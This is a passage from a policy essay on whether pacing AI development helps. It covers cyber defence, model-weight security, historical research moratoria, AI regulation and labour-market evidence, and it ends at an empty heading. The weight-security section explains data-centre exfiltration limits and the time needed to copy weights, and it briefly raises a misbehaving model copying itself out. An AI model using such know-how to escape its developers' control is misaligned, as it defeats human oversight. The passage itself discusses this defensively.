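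These attacks fit poorly with the idea that defenders need time to find hidden flaws before attackers do, because the victims had left known weaknesses open and could have closed them without Mythos Preview. A longer delay would have prevented the attacks only if the victims had used it to do basic maintenance they had already put off.

Defenders also find it harder to hand work over to AI. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely. An attacker loses little if its AI breaks something on a stranger's network, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its AI shuts down the wrong server. The hospital therefore needs people to approve changes and agree on who is responsible for mistakes, and these arrangements take time to work out however good the AI is.

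### The cost of patching in a hurry

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or caused by an attack.

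The link to AI is indirect. Organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and a hurried repair can break something else. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such a repair. Microsoft blamed its own outage partly on a failed server upgrade and said AI had not caused it. One confirmed case from a single week is weak evidence that hasty patching has become a widespread problem.

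But outages will probably increase somewhat if the number of patches grows and testing doesn't improve. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. A company that installs 50 patches a month then has about a 5 percent chance of at least one outage in a given month. If it installs 250, the chance is 22 percent. In May, Anthropic noted that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

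Companies can test patches on a few machines first, but every day of testing leaves the other machines open to attack. If attackers got the next AI model later, companies could test for longer at the same risk, so a delay would help even an organisation that already installs every patch.

### A flaw found before anyone relied on it

The HAWK signature scheme shows how much easier it is to fix a technology before people start using it. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or issued a software update. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

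Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps an attacker needs. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the attack from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, which is roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

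HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They could act so quickly because no one had deployed it. If banks and phone makers had spent ten years building it into their products, they would have had to replace it, and messages already signed with it might no longer have been trustworthy.

This case supports checking new technology before adopting it, but it is weaker support for slowing AI. A capable model found the flaw, and if that model had arrived two years later, HAWK might have become a standard first. It helped that the model's developer looked for flaws and told the designers about this one, and that other people had no equally good model to find it with.

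### Protecting model weights

Patching protects other people's software, but AI companies also have to protect their own models. Even if a company withholds a model from release, a thief who copies the weights can run the model on private machines and remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the copy back.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal model weights and describes five levels of protection. The third level should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. The fourth should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and the fifth should stop their top-priority operations.

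Some of the measures are mainly a matter of management, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer employees access and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Others need special buildings and equipment, such as isolated networks and chips that keep the weights encrypted while the model is running. The RAND report concludes that protection against the most capable states will need much more investment over several years. Hardware takes the longest because engineers have to design, manufacture and test it before a company can move its models onto it.

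One of the more practical measures limits how fast data can leave a data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If no more than 100 kilobytes a second can leave, a thief needs

10^12 ÷ 10^5 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days,

to copy all of it, and the guards have that long to notice. At 100 megabytes a second, the theft takes less than three hours. But a model that serves millions of customers has to send out a lot of data, so a tight limit is easier to apply to an unreleased one.

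When Anthropic first put its stricter security standard into effect in 2025, the standard covered criminals and most other attackers but explicitly excluded states that make the company a special target. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 may be long enough to repair particular security weaknesses, but it is far too short to build isolated data centres. Even the year or two that Amodei wants would probably be enough only if companies had ordered the equipment before it began.

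Strong security also slows research, because staff on an isolated network can't freely use outside software or share results. A company in a close race therefore has a reason to put it off, and a rule that slows all its rivals would weaken that reason. Isolated networks would also make it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself out of the company.

### Delayed release or slower development

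Delaying a model's public release lets defenders use it while attackers can't. Slower development doesn't give defenders this advantage, because it delays their tools too. For a single model, a well-run restricted release is therefore probably better for security than building the model later and releasing it to everyone at once.

The advantage lasts only until attackers can get an equivalent model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A lag of four to seven months would put a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, although AISI warns that open models may take longer to match its jump. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable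 models within 6 to 12 months. One company can't prolong the advantage much by holding back its own model, since it doesn't control its rivals.

A delay also gives a company time to improve its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of test requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company's safeguards don't stop people who run an open model of similar ability on their own machines.

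The difference is larger when one model follows another. Suppose each new model can find 3,000 serious flaws that earlier ones missed, and defenders repair 500 a month. The table shows how many flaws are still unrepaired when each model becomes public.

| Policy | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model every 3 months, released at once | 3,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| New model every 3 months, each released 3 months late | 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
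| New model every 6 months, released at once | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| New model every 6 months, each released 3 months late | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Delaying releases lowers every figure by 1,500, but the backlog keeps growing because new flaws still turn up faster than defenders can patch them. Halving the speed of development stops the growth. Patching 1,000 flaws a month would work just as well, because defenders could then keep up with a new model every three months.

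Defenders might also catch up at the faster pace if software runs out of serious flaws. The single minor flaw found in curl suggests that repeated searches eventually leave little to find. Developers can have AI check new code before they release it, and many Glasswing partners already do. Anthropic hopes that defenders will gain a permanent advantage. In that case, extra time would help even if companies eventually built the same models, because each repair would still be in place when the more dangerous model arrived. The need for delay would be greatest over the next few years, while old code full of flaws is still running on machines that nobody updates.

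A delayed release does nothing, though, about attacks by unreleased models, such as the one on Hugging Face.

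## Past moratoria and delayed laws as a test of institutional adaptation

Rules on how companies use unreleased models would have to come from governments, which usually work slowly. Advocates of pacing hope slower AI development would give officials time to write good rules, but officials may also let that time pass without writing them. Biologists paused one kind of risky research in 1974, and the US government paused funding for another in 2014, both times to work out how to do the research safely. More recently, the European Union postponed part of its AI law because people weren't ready for it.

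### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms and to copy this "recombinant DNA" by growing it in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a virus that can cause tumours. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that a colleague worried this DNA could endanger laboratory staff if it got into bacteria, and that Berg agreed to hold off on further research with it. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some other scientists were soon asking for the materials to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

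In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories, who included the inventors of the technique, wanted the delay to last until the hazards were better understood or there were adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. They acknowledged that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

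They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. No law backed the moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that scientists everywhere complied. Both helped organise the meeting, so they aren't neutral witnesses, and nobody inspected laboratories to check.

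NIH set up its committee in October 1974. The following February, about 150 people, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Though they had few data on the hazards, they decided that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, but that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments. The pause had lasted seven months, and the meeting took place on the schedule the signatories had requested.

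The NIH committee adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules and then spent more than a year on detailed ones. Most people who commented on its first full draft thought it too lax. Another group revised the draft, and in December 1975 the committee voted item by item on three competing versions. NIH issued the guidelines in the summer of 1976, so most of the rule-writing took place after research had resumed.

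The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. At the middle of its three levels, only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so a spill might still leave about 10,000 alive. The riskier experiments needed physical barriers too.

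### Safer research or only later research

By 1995, scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. NIH had repeatedly loosened its rules. In January 1980, for example, it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of all studies used (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

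Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the episode a remarkable success but think the early fears were greatly overstated. If the danger was small, the moratorium can't have prevented much harm, and the lack of accidents doesn't show that the precautions worked. The postponed experiments happened some months later and may have been hardly any safer.

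The moratorium is better evidence of what institutions can do. Within two years, scientists and NIH went from a vague worry to detailed rules, which NIH could change as it learned more without going back to Congress. NIH had strong enforcement power because it funded most of the research. Companies without NIH funding followed the rules voluntarily.

The organisers at Asilomar also kept the agenda small. They deliberately left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, partly because they had no time for it. Critics have complained ever since about this omission and about who was invited, but the meeting could hardly have finished in four days if it had tried to settle the ethical questions too.

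### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a dangerous virus more contagious or more deadly, usually to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2012, two teams published experiments in which they altered a bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, workers at one federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax bacteria, and researchers at another found forgotten vials of smallpox.

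That October, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or other funding to stop such experiments voluntarily. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent work on public health or national security. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials expected outside advice to take six months and the policy another three.

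The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research for 38 months. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the number of affected projects at 21. The government's biosecurity advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months. It concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and it recommended an expert review before the government funded any research of that kind. It also wanted the government to consider ways to oversee this research regardless of who funded it. Officials took another 19 months to turn the advice into a rule.

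NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on the day the health department published its new framework. Under the framework, agencies had to send a proposal to a review group drawn from across the department if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would involve a virus or other pathogen that researchers had made more contagious or deadly and that could cause a pandemic. The group gave nonbinding advice after considering, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question.

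By September 2022, the group had reviewed only three proposals. Two were bird flu projects that the government had paused in 2014, and both went ahead after a review in 2018. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) counts four referrals by July 2025. Researchers made three of the projects acceptable by changing them or removing parts, and the fourth got no money. The rule therefore made some experiments safer, or stopped them, but it reached very few.

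One reason may be that dangerous experiments of this kind are rare. Another may be that agencies overlooked some. In 2023, GAO complained that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so officials could interpret it differently. It recommended a clear standard, but the department still didn't have one in December 2025, eight years after the framework came out.

Nobody can say how much risk the pause removed. None of the sources that GAO reviewed identified an accident or outbreak that definitely resulted from this research, although some suggested it might have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Experts also disagreed about whether the research helped to produce vaccines, so the harm from delaying it is just as uncertain.

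### A second suspension

The government wrote a stricter policy in 2024, and universities prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH suspended funding for the most dangerous research in the meantime.

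The science office missed its deadline in September. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the failure. The new policy came out in late July 2026, nearly 15 months after the order. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for gain-of-function research that it defines as dangerous and requires a single independent body to review borderline cases, normally within 90 days. But agencies had another 180 days to write their own guidance, and the suspension continues until they have done so and the review body exists.

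The policy still doesn't bind laboratories that take no federal money. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require legislation. Ten years earlier, the advisory board had asked the government to look into this gap.

| Delay | What stopped | Time planned for new rules | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | About 6 months to an international meeting | 7 months to interim rules, 2 years to detailed ones |
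| Gain-of-function, 2014 | New federal funding | 9 months | 38 months |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Federal funding | 4 months | Nearly 15 months, with guidance still to come |

All three delays were supposed to last until the work was done. In 1974, however, the scientists also had a scheduled meeting at which they would have to make a decision. The officials in 2014 had only a target, and they faced no consequences for missing it. Most of the scientists at Asilomar also had a reason to finish the rules because they wanted to resume their experiments. Officials lose much less by writing a policy slowly than researchers do when their grants stop.

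### The EU postpones its own rules

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Its largest set of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide asylum claims. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days before that date and postponed them.

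Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and migration, is 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The new deadline for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws is 2 August 2028.

A shortage of technical standards was one reason for the delay. The AI Act's requirements are broad: a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would define how to measure accuracy. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed that deadline.

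In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were available, as FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes. The final law sets fixed dates instead. This puts more pressure on the standards bodies, since nobody can extend the delay by working slowly. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to postpone the duties a second time.

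It is too early to say whether Europe will use the 16 months well. The speed of AI progress probably explains only part of the original delay, because the standards cover areas such as record-keeping and data quality, which don't change completely with every new model. Besides moving dates, the amending law banned additional uses of AI and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

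The postponement differs from pacing because the EU delayed the law without slowing the technology. Companies can keep selling high-risk systems while the standards bodies work, so people go 16 more months without the promised protection. If companies had stopped selling these systems until the standards were ready, the delay would have reduced people's exposure to them. The high-risk duties also have little to do with catastrophe, since the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models under separate rules.

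### What the United States had in place by December 2026

Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI safety when President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It expressly says that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5's withdrawal, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice.

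The Commerce Department acted three days after the model's release, which shows that the government can move very fast when it already has a usable legal power, even one Congress created for a different purpose. But it had no known procedure for deciding which models are safe enough. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether officials have spent the months since June building a competent regulator.

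The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators, and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. Neither measure limits how fast a company may develop AI.

California and New York went further than Congress by passing laws on frontier AI in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents, but they don't let a state block a dangerous model.

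California's law is the best example of legislators using a delay. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and asked a group of experts to study the question. They reported the following June, and he signed the transparency law exactly a year after the veto. The second bill had much wider support, partly because it demanded less, so whether the year improved the law depends on what one wanted from it.

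The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. No pause followed, but governments have since had 44 months to act. The EU passed a law and postponed much of it, three American states required disclosure, and the US federal government responded ad hoc. This is evidence against the idea that governments mainly lacked time. Much of the American activity came in the last few months, after Claude Mythos Preview showed what AI could do to computer security.

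A supporter of delay could reply that the 44 months came too early. Amodei thinks the dangers were so unclear in 2023 and 2024 that detailed laws would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Officials might use extra time much better now that they can see the dangers. But the gain-of-function board also knew what it wanted regulated, and its advice remained unfinished for years.

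### Why law lags behind technology

Law lags behind technology partly because legislation has many stages. Somebody has to notice a problem, legislators have to agree on a response, officials have to write detailed rules and hire inspectors, and companies need time to comply, all while the technology keeps changing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act's first duties for high-risk AI systems will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

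Slower AI development makes new rules less out of date if legislators keep working at the same speed. Suppose they need 24 months to get from noticing a danger to enforcing a rule. If a new generation of models arrives every four months, the rule will be six generations out of date when it takes effect, compared with three if a generation takes eight months. But if legislators feel less pressure and take 48 months, the rule will be six generations out of date even at the slower pace.

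The gain-of-function cases suggest this is a serious possibility, since officials with no pressing deadline took about four times as long as they had planned. But very fast progress doesn't always make legislators hurry, because they may give up on a bill they expect to be obsolete before it passes.

A law that names particular models or tests will soon be out of date, while one that requires an agency to keep danger below some level can last for decades if the agency updates the details. NIH did this with recombinant DNA. The 2026 gain-of-function policy begins to apply this approach to AI. It generally doesn't ban purely computational research, such as designing a new organism on a computer, but it sets up a group of officials to monitor how AI is changing biology. A delay would probably be most useful for building agencies like these, because they can respond to later models that their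 founders didn't foresee.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a fast legislature would face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change or restrict, but people can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

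Cars are a simple example. In 1900, a city could have planned its streets to keep traffic away from homes, but hardly anyone could have predicted suburbs and smog. By 1970 the effects were obvious, but by then millions of people lived in places where they needed a car.

Waiting alone does little to make a technology's effects easier to foresee. When scientists met at Asilomar, they had almost as little evidence about the hazards of recombinant DNA as when the pause began. They learned that the hazards were small mainly by doing experiments afterwards, with precautions in place. This is learning by doing in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, and a complete halt would have prevented it. If AI resembles recombinant DNA in this respect, officials will learn more from limited use under observation than from a pause. They could also learn from tests on models that companies have built but not released,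 which is one reason for a waiting period before release.

Delay can do more to keep a technology easy to change, but only if it slows the technology's spread. HAWK's designers could withdraw their signature scheme in a day because no one was using it. But most pacing proposals would let companies keep selling their existing models. Suppose a rule delays the next model by a year, and in that year ten thousand firms dismiss the staff who check the current model's work. Changing course would then be harder than before the delay, though the firms would depend on a weaker model than they would have without it.

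Postponing a law makes this half of the dilemma worse. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their developers later change the design significantly. Delaying the start by 16 months therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. Some developers may hurry to sell a system before December 2027 so that it is exempt.

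Amodei describes a way to manage the dilemma. Governments would first require transparency, which imposes little burden and produces evidence about risks. They would write stricter laws once the evidence showed where they were needed. He thinks that time has come, and he now wants mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. He would model the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

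His plan depends on governments moving quickly from evidence to law, and he worries that the early steps are at least a year behind AI. Governments could shorten that gap by passing the stricter rules in advance, to take effect when a test shows a specified danger. They would still have to choose the right tests before they understood the danger, so this would reduce the dilemma but not remove it.

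### Productive and empty delays

The recombinant DNA moratorium produced rules quickly because a few people had a limited task, a deadline and a strong wish to resume their work. NIH already employed experts and controlled the funding. During the gain-of-function pause, the advisory board also had a clear task and produced useful advice. Most of the delay occurred in government, where no one had a deadline. After the government finally issued a rule, no one kept improving it the way NIH had improved its guidelines.

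A pause in AI development could copy some of this. Companies and governments could agree in advance which tests or laws the pause was for, set a date for deciding whether to resume, and have an agency that already has staff write the rules. Having developers help write them would speed things up, as it did in 1975. AI companies would have the same reason to finish quickly as the university biologists did, but they have far more money at stake and so would have a much stronger reason to make the rules weak.

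So few cases are weak evidence. People remember Asilomar partly because it went well, and a moratorium that failed quietly would be harder to find. The danger in that case also seems to have been small, so it can't show how institutions behave when a technology is catastrophic. No one can observe what would have happened without the delay in any of these cases, and NIH might have written guidelines by 1976 anyway.

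The pressure to continue research was also weaker in 1974. Stanford University applied for a patent on recombinant DNA techniques that November, but Genentech, the first company to exploit them, wasn't founded until 1976. AI developers today already have large revenues and rivals in other countries.

The difference in funding may matter most. Governments could pause or regulate both kinds of biology research largely because they funded it. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so the US government can't stop it by withholding grants. A binding slowdown would need a new law or an unusual use of an existing one, such as export controls. Legislators would then have to do some of their hardest work before the slowdown gave them any extra time.

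## Labour-market evidence on the speed of change

Workers also need time to adapt, and economists have measured how slowly they do it. The claim is that spreading a given number of job losses over more years does less harm, because more workers retire, retrain or find other work before their employers would have dismissed them. That could be true even if AI ends up doing the same work. The evidence comes from older technologies, foreign trade and the first few years of AI. It measures harm to workers, so linking it to catastrophe requires further argument.

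### How slowly people leave a shrinking occupation

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, model an economy in which machines do certain jobs more and more cheaply. Wages in those jobs fall along with the cost of the machines, while wages elsewhere rise. Workers in the affected jobs move to other occupations at a slow, steady rate, because it takes time to find a new job or learn a new skill. In the long run everyone earns more, but workers who are slow to leave the affected jobs may see their pay fall for years.

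Lehr and Restrepo fit the model to the automation of routine work in the US, such as clerical and factory jobs. People who did this work in 1985 had 16 percent slower wage growth by 2007 than comparable workers. The model reproduces a loss that large only if few of them move to other occupations, about 2.7 percent a year. The rate for workers competing with Chinese imports is 1.8 percent. Another 2 percent retire each year, and the young people who replace them in the workforce start in other occupations.

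Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people and machines will take over 400 of the jobs, leaving 600. If 2.7 percent of the workers move and 2 percent retire each year, 95.3 percent stay. If employers hire nobody, 1,000 × 0.953² ≈ 908 workers remain after two years, and employers have to dismiss 308 of them. After ten years, 1,000 × 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 618 remain, and employers have to dismiss only 18.

| | Dismissals over 2 years | Dismissals over 10 years |
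|---|---|---|
| Workers can move to other occupations | 308 | 18 |
| Workers can only retire | 360 | 217 |

The second row matters for AI because, if AI takes over many kinds of work at once, workers have fewer other jobs to move into, and a slow transition protects far fewer of them.

Ten years is also much longer than most pacing proposals would add. If Amodei's extra year or two stretched a two-year transition to three or four years, dismissals would fall from 308 to about 266 or 225, respectively. The employer avoids dismissals by not hiring, so part of the harm falls on young people who would otherwise have got those jobs.

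Governments have misjudged this speed before. Colombia cut most of its tariffs within two years of 1990, partly because ministers feared that opponents would block a gradual reform. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3 percent of affected workers moved to other work each year. The rate would have had to be about 20 percent to justify such a fast reform.

### Taxing the use of machines or slowing their progress

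For routine automation, Lehr and Restrepo recommend taxing the machines at 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade, then phasing the tax out. If workers can save, the best policy keeps the machines out almost entirely for four or five years so that people can prepare. Without the tax, workers in the affected jobs lose the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of lifetime consumption, while everyone else gains 8 percent. The tax turns the workers' loss into a gain of up to 1 percent and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 or 2 percentage points.

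Lehr and Restrepo tested slower AI development separately. When they made the machines improve at half the speed, with no tax, average welfare fell by 0.42 percent.

An example shows why the two policies differ. Suppose two employers each pay a worker $100 a day, and one machine could do the first worker's job for $99 a day and another could do the second worker's job for $50. A 5 percent tax raises the price of the first machine to about $104, so the first employer keeps the worker, and society loses only the $1 a day the machine would have saved. The second employer still buys the machine and pays $2.50 a day in tax, which the government can give to displaced workers. If slower progress makes both machines 5 percent more expensive instead, the first worker still keeps the job, but nobody receives the extra $2.50.

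Pacing slows AI progress but leaves companies free to use the AI that already exists, so in this model it is a poor way to protect workers. The 0.42 percent is small compared with the dangers pacing is meant to reduce, and the model does not include catastrophes. The result therefore weakens the argument that pacing protects workers but has little effect on the other reasons for it.

### When displaced workers can't borrow

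*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) is more favourable to slowing down. Workers who lose their jobs to automation can usually expect their earnings to rise again after a few years in a new occupation. They would benefit from borrowing against that future income, but banks rarely lend to people without work. An extra dollar in the bad years is therefore worth a great deal to them, and firms ignore this when deciding how soon to automate. As a result, firms automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality.

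Beraja and Zorzi match their model to the US since 1980, when 56 percent of workers had routine jobs. Pay in those jobs eventually falls 36 percent behind pay in other jobs, and half of the gap opens within 15 years. People who change occupation lose 18 percent of their productivity.

Without intervention, automation in the model takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy extends this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, peaks at about 7 percent and ends after about 25 years. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of consumption. Because the economy produces less in the meantime, other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi estimated it at 4 percent in a 2022 draft, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on details of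 the model.

AI could strengthen or weaken the case for slowing automation. Slowing it brings a larger gain when the pay gap opens faster than it did after 1980, which seems likely if AI displaces people within a few years. But automation in the model raises consumption by only 5.3 percent over 40 years, so delaying it means giving up little consumption. Delay would mean giving up more if AI made the economy grow much faster.

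Governments could give displaced workers money instead. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the US would have to pay each worker about $19,000, or $1.1 trillion in total, to help them as much as the tax does. That is about 40 times the long-run cost of the existing US programme for workers displaced by trade.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another reason why firms may automate too much. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so every firm loses sales. If ten equal firms compete, a firm that dismisses its staff bears only a tenth of those lost sales. The paper proposes a tax that would charge that firm for the other nine tenths. This is also a tax on using AI, and officials would need to know how much each firm has automated to collect it.

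### What happened in regions exposed to Chinese imports

The best evidence on how long such losses last comes from trade. Imports from China rose quickly in the 1990s and 2000s and drove many American factories out of business. The increase levelled off in 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the most exposed regions still had lower employment and incomes in 2019.

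From 2000 to 2019, import competition reduced the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, which was 55 percent of the total decline in that share. Autor and colleagues report that 86 percent of this loss showed up as lower overall employment rather than being replaced by other jobs. Few people moved into other local work or left the region, and low-paid workers lost the most. Cheaper goods partly offset the losses, but average real incomes still appear to have fallen in a substantial fraction of local areas.

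These losses are consistent with the slow movement of workers in Lehr and Restrepo's model. If 1.8 percent of workers move each year and 2 percent retire, half are still in the shrinking industry after nearly 18 years.

The China shock supports the case for gradual change, but it also shows how gradual the change would have to be. Imports from China had been growing for almost two decades when they levelled off, and many regions had still not adjusted nine years later. A delay of a year or two in AI development is short by comparison.

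It is hard to say whether AI or a trade shock is worse for workers, because the two differ in several ways. A factory was often a town's main employer, so its closure also hurt local shops and lowered house prices. AI mainly threatens office work, which is spread across large cities with many other employers. A laid-off accountant in Chicago probably has more options than a furniture worker in a small town had in 2005. But Chinese competition affected only a small part of the workforce, which Lehr and Restrepo estimate at 1.6 percent, and left other occupations for people to enter. AI may keep improving until it can also do the jobs that displaced workers have retrained for.

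### The missing office jobs

AI's effects have so far been much less visible. The most striking recent figure comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. They reported that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs.

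The employer in the example above would behave in roughly this way, and there are signs that this is hurting beginners. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of advertised vacancies was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed.

The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. The timing supports their caution. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) dated the start of job losses in the main white-collar industries to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out and hardly any company could have replaced staff with it. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that office employment would have kept growing at its old rate, which nobody can check.

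Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI helps separate its effect from that of high interest rates, which affect both groups. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, makes this comparison for new graduates. Those with the degrees most exposed to AI initially had employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower than less exposed graduates, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. This is the strongest sign that AI is already hurting some workers. But the exposed degrees may also lead to industries that had overhired, which could explain some of the difference. Hale (2026), in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, covers a report that AI is not the main reason for graduate unemployment.

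*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations by how much people use Anthropic's Claude for the work. Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment up to 2025. Real wage growth in the most exposed occupations had slowed by 6.7 percent since 2023, and far more among the lowest-paid workers, while top earners saw no significant change. They conclude that firms are using AI to hold down pay. This pattern is a little odd for a technology that mostly does office work, and it may partly reflect the end of the large pay rises that low-paid workers got after the pandemic.

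Economy-wide US data on AI and jobs are inconclusive. St. Onge and Antoni (2026) write in *Why aren't employers hiring right now?* that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but added only about 50,000 jobs a month, while unemployment stayed at 4.2 percent. A later monthly report showed 70,000 new jobs in professional and business services, one of the sectors most exposed to AI, according to Walla's *דוח התעסוקה הפתיע* (2026), but a single month is weak evidence either way. AI has probably made it harder for some graduates to start an office career, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the shortfall in hiring.

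### Better models and slower adoption

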